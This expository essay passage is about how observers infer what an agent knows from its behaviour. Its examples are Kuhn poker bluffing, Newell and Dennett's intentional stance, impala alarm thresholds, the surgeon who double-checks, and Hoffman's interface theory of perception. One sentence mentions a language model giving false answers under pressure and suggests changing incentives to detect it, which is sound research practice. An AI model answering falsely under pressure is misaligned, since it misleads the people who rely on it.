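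She has to bluff at the right rate. Suppose the second player has the queen and she bets. He knows she has the king or the jack. These were equally likely before she bet, but she bets with the king three times as often as with the jack, so the probability that she has the jack is now 1/4. If he gives up, he loses one unit. If he matches the bet, he wins two units one time in four and loses two otherwise, which averages (1/4 × 2) − (3/4 × 2) = −1, the same loss. If she bluffed less often, he would do better to give up every time, and then she could gain by bluffing more. If she bluffed more often, he would match every bet and her bluffs would lose money.

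A bystander sees neither card but knows how she plays. The three cards are equally likely, so his initial uncertainty about her card is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. She has looked at her card, so she has all of that information.

The probability that she bets is (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 4/9. The probability that she has the king, given that she bets, is (1/3) / (4/9) = 3/4, which leaves 1/4 for the jack. The uncertainty that remains after a bet is

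−(3/4 log₂ 3/4 + 1/4 log₂ 1/4) ≈ 0.81 bits.

She passes with probability 5/9. In that case she has the queen with probability (1/3) / (5/9) = 3/5 and the jack with probability 2/5, which leaves the bystander with about 0.97 bits of uncertainty. On average, his uncertainty is (4/9 × 0.81) + (5/9 × 0.97) ≈ 0.90 bits. He has therefore learned 1.58 − 0.90 = 0.68 bits from her opening move, less than half of what she knows.

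If she never bluffed and bet only with the king, he would gain about 0.92 bits, so bluffing with one jack in three reduces what he learns by a quarter. Another of Kuhn's best strategies is never to bet first, even with the king, and to wait for the other player to bet. Her opening move then carries no information about her card. She loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand under any of Kuhn's best strategies, which he attributes to her having to move first. An observer who measured her knowledge by what he could learn from her opening move would get a different figure for each strategy, though she sees her card every time.

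Her knowledge does improve her results. Against Kuhn's best second player, a woman who never looked at her card could do no better than to bet every time, and she would lose 1/9 of a unit per hand, twice as much as the player who looks. So an observer who knows she wants to win can find evidence of her knowledge in her results. He would probably have to watch thousands of hands, because the difference is small compared with the luck of the cards.

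### Ascribing beliefs and aims together

When the murderer hears "no", the householder may be an honest man who wrongly thinks his friend has left, or a deceiver who knows his friend is upstairs. The murderer can't infer what the householder believes without assuming something about what the householder wants, or vice versa.

In *The Knowledge Level*, the computer scientist Allen Newell (1980) built this dependence into a definition of knowledge. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, including its circuits and the symbols its programs process. Newell proposed a further level above the symbols, at which an observer describes the machine, or a person, as an agent with goals, knowledge and a body that can act. At this level, the agent follows the *principle of rationality*, which means that if it knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell defines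 knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent that lets the observer work out its behaviour from this principle.

An observer might assume that the householder's goal is to keep his friend alive, and that he knows his friend is upstairs and the murderer will go away if he hears "no". The principle then predicts that the householder will say "no". If the observer instead assumes that his goal is to tell the truth, it predicts "yes". The observer needs no theory of how the householder's brain stores any of this. Newell describes knowledge as a potential for action, which is close to Ryle's view.

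Knowledge in Newell's sense can be false. He grants that philosophers would say artificial intelligence deals only in beliefs, and that his theory leaves out their worries about certainty. In his sense, the honest householder "knows" that his friend has left even while the friend is upstairs. So the principle of rationality can help an observer work out what an agent believes, but the observer also has to check the facts and, as Edmund's lucky skating shows, ask how the agent came by its belief.

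Newell also stresses that descriptions at this level often fail to predict what an agent will do. His example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a king makes his daughter's lover choose between two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other a beautiful woman he will have to marry. The princess finds out which is which and nods towards one of the doors. Her lover opens it, and the story ends before the reader learns what is behind it. Newell argues that even a complete account of the princess's knowledge would not tell us what she chose, because she wants her lover to live but can't bear to lose him to a rival.

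The lover faces a simpler version of the murderer's problem, because he has no doubt that the princess knows where the tiger is. Unless he also knows which outcome she prefers, her nod gives him no reason to choose one door over the other.

The poker player's choice is just as hard to predict when she has the jack, though she has only one goal. She loses one unit on average whether she bets or passes against a second player who uses Kuhn's best strategy. Under Newell's principle, equally good ways to reach a goal are equally acceptable, so the principle doesn't predict which she will choose.

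Some years earlier, the philosopher Daniel Dennett had described a similar way of predicting behaviour. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its moves. From the *physical stance*, the person uses the laws of nature to work out what the computer's parts will do. From the *design stance*, the person assumes that the computer works as its designers intended and follows its program. Both are hopeless in the middle of a game against a good machine, so the person adopts the *intentional stance*: they treat the computer as a rational player that has certain information and wants to win, and ask what its best move would be.

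Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives rules for ascribing beliefs and desires and predicting behaviour from them. The observer first treats the object as a rational agent. He works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. Then he predicts that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes. As a rule, he should assume that it believes every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. For example, a man who watched someone load a gun will find it hard to persuade anyone that he didn't know it was loaded. False beliefs and harmful desires need a special explanation.

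These rules help the murderer somewhat. If he saw the friend run in a minute ago while the householder held the front door open, he should assume that the householder knows where the friend is. He should also assume that the householder wants his friend to live, as most people would. Both assumptions make it more likely that the householder is lying than that he is honestly mistaken, so the murderer should not trust the "no".

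Newell and Dennett disagree about what such descriptions achieve. Newell thinks the knowledge level is as real as the circuits, and he objects that Dennett's stances exist only as the observer's way of seeing a system. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, likewise reads Dennett as holding that the stance's success is a practical matter, whether or not the object really has beliefs. By 1981, Dennett was arguing that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in great detail. But he also allows that the stance works on clams and thermostats, so an observer who succeeds with it may have found only competent goal-pursuit. These differences may matter less for measuring what people know, since Pirolli and Wilson, in *A Theory of the Measurement of Knowledge Content, Access, and Learning*, combine the two accounts into one "Newell-Dennett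 framework".

### Changing the incentives

An observer who has to ascribe beliefs and aims together may find many pairs that fit the same behaviour. He could even suppose that the agent wants to do exactly what it does, and then any beliefs would fit. Newell rejects a move of this kind. He says that a theorist who gives an agent preferences that settle every choice directly has stopped explaining its actions by its goals and its knowledge of how to reach them.

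That excludes the silliest pairs, but sensible ones remain. Suppose a second woman plays Kuhn's game and never intends to bluff. She is short-sighted and mistakes a third of her jacks for kings. She bets whenever she thinks she has the king, and otherwise plays as the first woman does. Both women bet with every king, no queens and a third of their jacks. An observer could see the cards after every hand for a year and still not know which of them was bluffing.

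Dennett accepts that ascriptions of beliefs and desires depend on each other. In his 1971 paper, he says only a few things anchor them: what a creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. These anchors rule out a householder who wants to die, but they don't separate the bluffer from the woman who misreads her cards, because both want to win and both act sensibly given their beliefs.

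The observer can learn more by changing what the agent stands to gain. Suppose that each player still puts one unit into the pot but can bet only half a unit. Kuhn shows that if the initial stake is a and the bet is a smaller amount b, the first player should bluff with probability b / (2a + b), which here is 0.5 / 2.5, or one time in five. A skilled bluffer will now bet with fewer of her jacks, while the short-sighted woman will still bet with a third of them, because the size of the bet doesn't affect how well she sees her cards. A quicker test would be to offer each woman a prize for naming her card correctly before a hand, which the bluffer would win every time.

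The observer could also pay the neighbour for each twin she names correctly. She would keep giving the wrong names, since she was already doing her best, but someone who had been lying for fun could start giving the right ones at once. The liar would have learned nothing new, so he must have known the names all along. The stranger uses the same method when he mentions that he is setting his watch, and the woman tells him "3:28" when she would otherwise have said "half past three". Researchers can also use it on a language model that gives false answers under pressure.

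The method also assumes that the agent's beliefs stay the same when the incentives change, and that the new incentive matters to it. *Grokking the intentional stance* points out that a description of an agent can fit everything it has done so far and still give no basis for predicting what it will do in new situations, unless the observer assumes something about how the agent works. A householder probably wouldn't give up his friend for money, so if he keeps saying "no" when the murderer offers him a hundred pounds, he may be mistaken about where his friend is, or he may know and be protecting him out of loyalty.

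If the friend's brother comes to the door with a horse and offers to take the friend to safety, the householder has a reason to tell the truth. If he now says "yes, he's upstairs", the householder almost certainly knew this when he said "no" to the murderer, unless he has been upstairs in between. If he says "no" again, he may still know where the friend is and be lying because he suspects that the murderer sent the brother.

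## False alarms and double checks

The householder tells the murderer something false on purpose, but an animal can also do well by getting things wrong without deceiving anyone. Suppose an impala hears a rustle behind a bush that is too loud for a mouse and could be a lion, and runs. If the noise came from a warthog, the impala has treated a harmless noise as a dangerous one. But running takes little effort and staying near a lion could be fatal, so the impala may be acting well every time, even if it makes this mistake again and again. An observer who counted its mistakes might conclude that it can't tell lions from warthogs.

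### When an impala should run

Let p be the probability, given what the impala has heard, that a lion made the noise. The impala can make two kinds of mistake. In a *false alarm*, it runs from a harmless noise and loses C_FA in energy and grazing. In a *miss*, it stays put when there is a lion and loses C_miss. Both figures count only losses beyond what the impala would have lost by responding correctly.

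If the impala runs, it makes a mistake only when the noise is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. If it stays, its expected cost is p × C_miss. It should run when staying would cost more:

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

Adding p × C_FA to both sides gives p × (C_FA + C_miss) > C_FA, and therefore

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

When the two mistakes are equally bad, the impala should run only if a lion is more likely than not. When a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it should run at any probability above 1/10, and when a miss is 99 times as bad, at any probability above 1/100. As McKay and Efferson (2010) point out in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, most of the drop in this threshold happens while the ratio is still small, so even a modest difference in harm can change behaviour a lot.

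The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2018) applies this reasoning to the body's defences in *The smoke detector principle*. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast because they want it to go off in every real fire. In his example, an animal uses 100 calories by running and loses 10,000 if a lion attacks, so it should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. Nesse counts the 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, so an animal that fails to run from one loses 9,900 more than if it had run. Putting 100 and 9,900 into the rule above gives the same 1 per cent.

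The impala example comes from an earlier article, Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005). Nesse supposes that the impala uses 300 kilocalories when it runs and loses 300,000 if it is attacked, which lowers the threshold for running to a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack. He writes that 999 of every 1,000 flights at this threshold will be false alarms, each wasteful but still the normal product of an optimal system. The impala needs only senses and reflexes that make it run at about the right point, without calculating anything.

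The figure of 999 applies only to noises exactly at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from a lion, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all the impala's flights. In Nesse's example, one noise in ten signals danger, and failing to flee from a lion is again a thousand times as harmful as fleeing needlessly. False alarms then make up 89 per cent of all flights.

He thinks that vomiting, coughing, pain and anxiety follow the same principle. A panic attack, for instance, is much like the response that would help someone escape from a lion, but it usually happens when there is no such danger. This helps explain why doctors can often suppress a defence without harm but occasionally do great harm, as when a patient who can't cough after surgery gets pneumonia.

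Nesse admits that he could not find data on how often real dangers and harmless events produce the same signals, so his numbers only illustrate the principle. He also doesn't think that every false alarm is a good bet. Animals adjust their thresholds, becoming calmer when a noise repeatedly turns out to be harmless and jumpier after each narrow escape. A panic attack may lower someone's threshold as if she had really escaped from danger, which makes another attack more likely, and eventually she may be afraid to leave the house. An observer who sees one false alarm can't tell whether it came from a well-set threshold or from one that is too low.

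### Sensitivity and the response threshold

An impala might run from a warthog because it can't hear the difference between warthogs and lions, or because it hears the difference fairly well but runs even when a lion is unlikely. *Signal detection theory* separates these explanations. Suppose that noises differ only in loudness, and that lions are louder than harmless animals on average. A graph of how often each loudness occurs would show two bell curves with a lot of overlap, one for harmless noises and one for lions. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well the impala can tell the two apart, measured as the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The *response threshold* is the loudness above which the impala runs. The impala can change its threshold without hearing any better or worse.

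*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes two alarm systems that warn of faulty products. When half the products are faulty and the threshold is neutral, the system with a d′ of 2.6 is right 90 per cent of the time, and the one with a d′ of 1.05 is right 70 per cent of the time.

Suppose the impala has a d′ of 1.5, lions make 10 per cent of the noises, a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 99. These are Nesse's costs from 2018 in units of 100 calories. Let loudness have a mean of 0 for harmless noises and 1.5 for lions, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Dividing the height of the lion curve at loudness x by the height of the harmless curve gives the *likelihood ratio*, which is

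exp(1.5x − 1.125)

Before the impala hears how loud the noise is, the odds of a lion are 1 to 9. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards.

To be right as often as possible, the impala should run when a lion is more likely than not. This requires a likelihood ratio above 9, so x must be above (ln 9 + 1.125) / 1.5 ≈ 2.21. To keep its losses as low as possible, it should run when the probability of a lion is above 1/100, or odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio then only has to be above 1/11, so x must be above (1.125 − ln 11) / 1.5 ≈ −0.85. The table shows how an impala would do over 1,000 noises if it used each threshold or ignored the noises.

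| | Runs from lions (of 100) | Runs from harmless noises (of 900) | Correct | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2.21 (most accurate) | 24 | 12 | 91% | 7.6 |
| Threshold −0.85 (cheapest) | 99 | 722 | 28% | 0.8 |
| Never runs | 0 | 0 | 90% | 9.9 |
| Always runs | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0.9 |

Moving the threshold from 2.21 to −0.85 makes the impala wrong most of the time but reduces its losses by nine tenths. It hears equally well at both thresholds. To check this, an observer can convert the proportions of lions and of harmless noises it runs from into standard deviations on a bell curve, then subtract the second from the first. At 2.21 the proportions are 23.7 and 1.3 per cent, which gives −0.71 − (−2.21) = 1.5. At −0.85 they are 99.1 and 80.2 per cent, which gives 2.35 − 0.85 = 1.5.

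The percentage of correct responses is a very poor guide to what an impala can hear. A deaf impala that never ran would be right 90 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than the most accurate impala and far more often than the one with the lowest costs. Costs are not much better, because a deaf impala that always ran would have a cost of only 0.9 per noise. An observer needs to know separately how the impala responds to lions and to harmless noises.

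Mutual information doesn't solve the problem either, since it changes with the threshold, as it did with the poker player's strategy. The impala's decision to run or stay carries about 0.05 bits of information about whether a lion is there with the accurate threshold, and about 0.02 bits with the more cautious one. The difference matters to animals that use their neighbours as lookouts. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* models animals that call as they flee, while members of another species listen. When an impala with the more cautious threshold runs, the probability of a lion rises only from 10 to 12 per cent, but when it stays, the probability falls to 0.5 per cent. Its neighbours therefore learn much more from seeing it stay than from seeing it run.

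Better hearing would let the impala run less often without taking more risks. In Nesse's case where 89 per cent of flights are false alarms, d′ is 2. If d′ rises to 4, the share falls to 65 per cent. So even an animal with excellent hearing should make more false alarms than justified flights if a miss is harmful enough.

People's thresholds can also move while their sensitivity (d′) stays roughly the same. In an experiment in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, three groups of 20 people received bad feedback, good feedback or neither. The group with bad feedback made more false alarms than the others, but d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in d′.

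### Does the impala believe there is a lion?

An impala that runs from a warthog may have mistaken it for a lion. Or it may have correctly judged that the chance of a lion was about 2 per cent, and run because that risk was too high. This distinction has caused a dispute about human beings.

Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed *error management theory* in 2000. They argue that when one kind of mistake has regularly been more harmful than another, natural selection favours minds that make the less harmful one, even if they make more mistakes overall. Their best-known finding is that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest in them. A man in the distant past who imagined interest wasted some time on courtship, whereas one who overlooked it lost a chance to have children. For women, trusting a man's commitment too readily was the more harmful mistake, because they might have had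 to raise a child alone. The theory therefore predicts that women will underestimate men's commitment, and Haselton and Buss found evidence of this too.

Ryan McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, doubt that such cases have to involve false beliefs. They discuss Stich's example of an animal that avoids any food that might be poisonous, and so misses a few good meals but avoids a fatal one. Stich describes the animal as believing that safe food is poisonous. McKay and Dennett say that it could have no opinion about the food and leave it alone when in doubt, which they call a cautious action policy. People likewise look before crossing a road that they are almost sure is empty. If they had to bet their lives on whether a car was coming, they would bet that it wasn't. They look because they believe there *might* be a car, and that belief is true even when the road is empty.

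McKay and Efferson make the same point with the actor George Clooney. Suppose missed opportunities matter so much to him that he will approach a woman if there is at least a 1 per cent chance she is interested, and he knows that 2 per cent of women are. He will approach every woman he meets, and 98 per cent will turn him down. An observer might think he is conceited, even though his beliefs about his chances are accurate.

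An impala's behaviour can completely hide whether it overestimates the chance of a lion or fears lions more. A second impala might hear as well as the first, but believe that lions make eleven noises in twelve, and mind a false alarm as much as a miss. It would run whenever it thought a lion was more likely than not. Since it starts with odds of 11 to 1 in favour of a lion, it would run whenever the likelihood ratio was above 1/11. It would therefore run from exactly the same noises as the first impala, which knows that lions are rare but fears them more. McKay and Efferson show that the uncertainty is greater still, because an agent may also be wrong about how much worse one mistake is than the other, or about whether it is in a situation where one is worse at all. Many combinations of these beliefs produce the same behaviour.

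The bet about the car suggests how an observer could tell a cautious agent with accurate beliefs from one with false beliefs. When both mistakes are equally bad, the cautious agent no longer has a reason to err on one side. If false alarms became as bad as misses, the impala that knows lions are rare would do best to raise its threshold to 2.21. The impala that thinks lions are everywhere would keep running, because it was already treating the two mistakes alike. This also suggests a limit to McKay and Dennett's objection. If a man still overestimates women's interest on a questionnaire when nothing depends on his answer, a false belief explains his answer better than a cautious action policy does, unless he has carried the policy over from situations where it did matter.

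Haselton and Buss replied that showing how natural selection could have managed without false beliefs doesn't show that it did. They suggested that believing a woman is interested might motivate a man to court her, or calm his fear of rejection. McKay and Dennett answer that a policy of approaching when in doubt would motivate him just as well. They also find it odd that natural selection would produce a fear of rejection and then a false belief to calm it. They are more impressed by a third suggestion, that the belief makes a man confident and women find confidence attractive. A policy might not have that effect, because the man would have to seem sure of himself, which is easiest if he really is.

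False beliefs might also take less effort to form. Dennett had earlier suggested that an animal may do better to believe it can't beat some rivals that it could beat, because a cruder classification takes less effort and allows for bad days. McKay and Efferson think error management theory needs some argument of this kind. If people could form accurate beliefs without any extra effort and then act on them cautiously, distorting the beliefs would gain nothing. McKay and Dennett agree that researchers can't settle the matter until they know what resources each mechanism requires. They add that even where natural selection has biased beliefs, the false ones may be a tolerable side effect of avoiding worse mistakes. They conclude that only *positive illusions*, such as people's flattering opinions of their own abilities and their children, are good candidates for false beliefs that are useful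 in themselves.

More recent evidence favours the view that when some mistakes are more serious than others, this affects people's choices directly, leading them to make more of the less serious ones. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) supports this with both a model and an experiment. In the model, a mental bias can also distort beliefs, but unless the bias is strong, beliefs often still evolve in the correct direction. So when people behave as if danger were more likely than it is, an observer should first ask how serious a mistake would be for them.

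### The surgeon who checks the notes

The person who looks before crossing an empty road may not quite know that it is empty. The philosopher Jessica Brown describes someone who does seem to know and should still check, in a case that Brian Weatherson (2024) quotes in full in *Inquiry*. A student is spending the day with a surgeon. In the morning the surgeon sees a patient with a diseased left kidney and decides to remove it that afternoon. When the student comes into the operating theatre, the patient is unconscious and the surgeon is reading the notes. The student asks a nurse whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. The nurse says that of course she does, but that she shouldn't operate before checking, given what it would mean to remove the wrong one.

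The rule for the impala also explains why the surgeon should check. An unnecessary check takes her about a minute. Suppose that removing the healthy kidney would be as bad as losing ten million minutes, or about 19 years, and that the notes would reveal any mistake. Then she should check if the probability that she has the wrong kidney in mind is more than about one in ten million, and few people's memories are reliable enough to put it below that. The student mistook a sensible precaution for a sign of ignorance, like an observer who sees the impala run from a warthog and concludes that it can't hear.

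But the rule only mentions probabilities, and philosophers disagree about whether a surgeon who ought to check can already know which kidney is diseased. Brown accepts what the nurse says and holds that the surgeon knows it is the left one, but can't yet rely on that in deciding where to cut. On this view, when a mistake would be terrible, people need something more than knowledge, such as greater certainty, before they act.

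Other philosophers think that people can always rely on what they know. If the surgeon knew which kidney was diseased, she could reason "it's the left one, so I'll remove the left one", and nobody could accuse her of taking a risk. So if operating straight away would be risky, then on this view she doesn't know which kidney is diseased. She might still have known it over lunch, with the same memory and evidence, when nothing depended on it. Theories on which knowledge depends on what matters to the person are called *interest-relative*.

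Jason Stanley defends a version in which a belief that would otherwise be knowledge can fail to be knowledge when the stakes are high. He and John Hawthorne wrote that there is something to be said for the view that a person who knows she has turned off the coffee pot shouldn't go back to check. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath state their version as a principle about reasons, which holds that if someone knows something, no weakness in her evidence for it prevents it from justifying her in drawing further conclusions. So if the surgeon can't conclude "I'll remove the left one" because her memory might be wrong, she doesn't know that it is the left one.

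Weatherson also holds an interest-relative theory, and he applies it to belief, evidence and rationality as well as knowledge. He thinks that long odds, as well as high stakes, can change whether someone knows something. Suppose someone offers to give a shopper a penny if the baker's is open, but she must pay £20 if it is closed. Losing £20 would be no disaster, but she should refuse unless she is more than 99.9 per cent sure that it is open. If knowledge depends on odds, she may know that the baker's is open when she sets out to buy bread but not when she considers the bet.

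Not caring about the stakes doesn't preserve a person's knowledge either. Weatherson imagines a man who can act in a way that will benefit him slightly if he is right and bring catastrophe on other people if he is wrong. He could easily check, but he is indifferent to these people, so he goes ahead. He turns out to be right, and nothing bad happens. Weatherson thinks the man was still reckless, and that he would not have been reckless if he had known. So what a person knows may depend on what she ought to care about as well as what she does care about.

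It is therefore surprising that Weatherson agrees with the nurse. He thinks that the surgeon can know which kidney is diseased and still be right to check, because checking can have a purpose other than gaining knowledge. His explanation, taken from Guido Melchior, begins with Florian, who has weighed out 24 grams of coffee on his best scales and wonders whether they still work. He can't find out by reading "24" off the same scales and noting that this is the right weight, because they would show the same figure if they had gone wrong. He can use an old set of scales, even if it is less accurate, because it might show a different figure.

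In the same way, relying on memory doesn't protect the surgeon from mistakes in that memory. If she had confused two patients since the morning, she would be just as confident about the left kidney now. Once she has read the notes, her belief depends on them, and she would have changed her mind if she had read "right" there. Weatherson calls such a belief sensitive. Sensitivity in this sense is closer to tracking and has nothing to do with d′. He thinks people can know things without this protection, but that it is often worth having. He adds that a simple rule of always checking before an operation probably does more good than leaving each surgeon to decide when to check.

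This also explains why the surgeon can't finish her check by saying "I know it's the left one, so it's the left one". Her reasoning would be valid and she would know its premise, but it would defeat the purpose of the check, just as Florian would defeat the purpose of his by using the same scales. Weatherson compares this with a court that leaves out some of the evidence for good reasons. He thinks Fantl and McGrath could likewise allow that a weakness in the surgeon's evidence gives her a reason to reopen the question, so long as it doesn't prevent her from using what she knows to answer other questions. But she is about to use what she knows to decide where to cut. If the possibility of a slip in her memory should stop her, it seems to prevent her from acting on what she knows, as Brown said.

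Weatherson thinks his account has an advantage when the surgeon keeps checking. Suppose she has read the notes sixteen times in sixteen minutes and picks them up again. It would sound absurd if the nurse defended her by saying that she knows which kidney it is but that getting it wrong would be terrible. On Weatherson's account, a seventeenth look guards only against her having misread the same page sixteen times, which isn't worth guarding against. He says anyone who separates knowledge from action because people double-check has to explain why they don't check a third and a fourth time, and he suspects this will be hard.

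It seems quite easy, though, if one compares the time a check takes with the loss it could prevent. Suppose that before the surgeon looks at the notes, she has a one in 10,000 chance of having the wrong kidney in mind. Since that mistake is as bad as losing ten million minutes, her expected loss is 1,000 minutes, and a one-minute check is well worth doing. If the check reduces the chance of a mistake to one in 100 million, her expected loss is a tenth of a minute, and another check would take more time than it could save. Someone who agrees with Brown can therefore say that the surgeon knew all along, but that she needed more than knowledge before she could operate, and one look at the notes gave her what she needed.

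Weatherson finds another of Brown's cases more difficult. A man discovers that his wife is having an affair and that his friend has known for weeks. The friend admits he knew, but says it would have been wrong to speak before he was absolutely sure, given the damage it would do. Weatherson thinks the friend had nothing more to learn by waiting, so he wasn't double-checking, and concludes that he didn't really know. People do sometimes say "I knew" when they only had the information somewhere in their heads, or had a bad feeling that turned out to be right, like a fan who says after a defeat that he knew his team would lose. Some friends may have known only in this sense. But a friend who had seen a letter and was waiting for the wife to confirm it seems to have had the same reason to wait as the surgeon, and it would be odd to say that only the surgeon knew.

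Suppose the student asks the surgeon about the patient over lunch. She says at once that it is the left kidney, and the notes later confirm it. For Brown, this is good evidence that she also knows it in the operating theatre, provided she hasn't forgotten. Someone who thinks that high stakes remove knowledge can reply that she knew it at lunch, when a mistake would have done no harm, but no longer knows it when she operates. Changing the stakes helped to show what the poker player and the householder knew, but on an interest-relative theory, it may also affect whether the agent knows.

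## Seeing what pays instead of what is there

An impala that runs from a warthog may be acting sensibly on an accurate belief about the danger, but the psychologist Donald Hoffman doubts that animals perceive the world accurately. According to his *interface theory of perception*, natural selection has shaped the senses of animals, including people, to show what is good or bad for them rather than what is there. He compares perception to a computer desktop. A user can open a file by clicking on a blue rectangle, but the file itself is neither blue nor rectangular, and the icon is useful because it hides the circuits. Hoffman and Prakash's *Objects of consciousness* (2014) argues that when a person sees a lion, something in the world causes the experience but almost surely doesn't resemble a lion.

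*Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (Martínez, 2019) discusses Hoffman's example of an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles, which have much the same colour and shine as a female's wing cases. Presumably a male approaches anything brown and shiny, which worked well until people started discarding bottles. If Hoffman is right, all perception works this way, and an animal's behaviour can be appropriate without its senses being accurate.

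### Two ways to sort four levels

Suppose an animal gets salt from sites that contain one, two, three or four units, all equally likely. Too little salt leaves it weak and too much makes it ill, so the four amounts are worth 1, 3, 3 and 1 to it. It comes across two random sites and has to choose one, but it can distinguish only two kinds of site.

If the animal's senses group the levels by amount, it can tell a low site (one or two units) from a high one (three or four). Both kinds of site are worth 1 or 3, and average 2, so the animal does no better than if it chose at random.

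If the animal's senses group the levels by payoff, it can tell a good site (two or three units) from a bad one (one or four). Both sites are bad a quarter of the time, and otherwise it can choose a good one. Its average payoff is (3/4 × 3) + (1/4 × 1) = 2.5. This animal does better, though it can't tell the poorest site from the richest.

Both groupings carry exactly one bit of information about the amount of salt, because each leaves two equally likely levels. They differ in which levels the animal can tell apart. In the preprint *When Does Less Information Pay?*, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) examine all 15 ways to group four equally likely states. In one comparison, a grouping that carries one bit allows perfect performance on a task, while one that carries 1.5 bits allows only 75 per cent. But they show that splitting a category never lowers the best result an animal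 can achieve, if the extra detail takes no extra resources. An animal that could tell all four levels of salt apart would also get 2.5. Grouping by payoff therefore has an advantage only if the animal can't spare the resources to distinguish every level.

### Competing ways of seeing

In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) tested this with evolutionary games, where strategies that score higher leave more offspring. In the simplest game, two animals choose in turn from three territories, each with 1 to 100 units of food. A "truth" animal sees the exact amounts and takes the best territory available. A "simple" animal sees a territory as green if it has more food than some boundary and as red otherwise, and picks a green one if it can. When the two meet, the "simple" animal chooses first, because seeing exact amounts takes longer. Each animal's score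 is the food it gets minus a deduction for the information it uses, which is one bit per territory for "simple" and log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits for "truth". With most boundaries, "simple" drove "truth" to extinction.

This doesn't yet support Hoffman's theory, as Mark and colleagues recognise. Every green territory has more food than every red one, so the "simple" animal sees less of the truth but nothing false. In these debates, perception is *veridical* if it preserves the structure of what it represents, such as the order of amounts. Mark and colleagues therefore ran another game, in which 50 units of food were best and the payoff fell on either side in a bell curve. "Truth" now had two rivals, each with three categories. The "critical realist" ordered its categories by amount, while the "interface" strategy ordered them by payoff, so that one colour could cover both very small and very large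 amounts. The table gives the average payoff of each strategy against an "interface" opponent.

| Strategy | Perception is free | "Truth" spends 10% of its payoff on perception |
|---|---|---|
| "Truth" | 64.5 | 58.0 |
| "Interface" | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| "Critical realist" | 59.1 | 58.7 |

When perception is free, "truth" does best against every opponent. It loses to "interface" once its costs rise above roughly 4 per cent of its payoff, or above 0.5 per cent when each territory has 30 resources to track. "Interface" beats "critical realist" whatever the cost of perception, because both use the same number of categories at the same cost. This result matches the salt example.

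To avoid overstating their findings, Mark and colleagues conclude only that natural selection *can* drive true perception to extinction, and they list simplifications that might affect the result. For instance, their environment never changes, and each animal keeps one strategy for life.

### Fitness beats truth

Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2020), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, turned the argument into a theorem about two animals with the same senses. Let P(w | x) be the probability that the world is in state w when the animal has sensation x, and let f(w) be what that state is worth to it. The truth-seeking animal takes each sensation to come from its most probable cause, and goes where that cause would be worth most. The fitness-seeking animal works out the expected payoff of each sensation,

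F(x) = Σ P(w | x) f(w)

and follows the sensation with the highest F. According to the theorem, the fitness-seeking animal consistently does better.

Suppose one smell comes from a site worth 10 in 40 per cent of cases, and from two kinds of worthless site in 30 per cent each. Another smell always comes from a site worth 6. The truth-seeker assumes the first smell comes from its most probable source, so it follows that smell expecting 10 and gets 4 on average. The fitness-seeker compares the average values of the two smells, 4 and 6, and follows the second.

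*On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) dismisses the theorem as circular, because evolution favours whatever improves fitness. It's true that no animal with these senses can beat one that maximises expected payoff, but the theorem also shows that the truth-seeker loses, which isn't circular. However, the truth-seeker is an odd representative of truth, because it discards everything it knows about the less probable causes. An impala that did this would treat every noise as harmless unless a lion was the most likely cause, and would soon be killed. If the truth-seeker remembered that the first smell had a 60 per cent chance of meaning nothing, it could weigh the probabilities by its needs and make the same choice as its rival. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (Worden, 2024) similarly argues that the fittest possible animal chooses as if it had solved an equation much like Bayes'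 theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, and that in this sense fitness depends on truth.

Hoffman's side can answer that the winner needs no probabilities, because natural selection could have given it a list on which one smell is worth 4 and the other 6. That list would be enough as long as the values stayed the same, and *$n$ Walks in the Fictional Woods* (2023) points out that the theorem assumes fixed senses and payoffs. If the animal's needs changed, its list would be useless, whereas an animal that knew what each smell was likely to come from could work out new values.

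Hoffman also argues that payoffs rarely follow the order of the facts. If four levels of salt have four different payoffs, there are 24 ways to assign them, and the payoff rises or falls steadily in only two. With ten levels, it does so in two out of about 3.6 million. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, also from Hoffman's group, concludes from theorems of this kind that natural selection does not support veridical perception unless one makes very restrictive assumptions about payoffs.

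But payoffs in nature aren't random. Martínez cites Cailin O'Connor, who finds it unwarranted to assume that payoffs are largely unrelated to the structure of the world. Similar amounts usually have similar effects, and if they didn't, an animal would gain nothing by perceiving amounts. Nearly all of the 3.6 million assignments give similar amounts very different payoffs, so counting them shows little. A bell curve does give similar amounts similar payoffs, though, and Hoffman needs only one bell curve for the salt example.

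### When the animal's needs change

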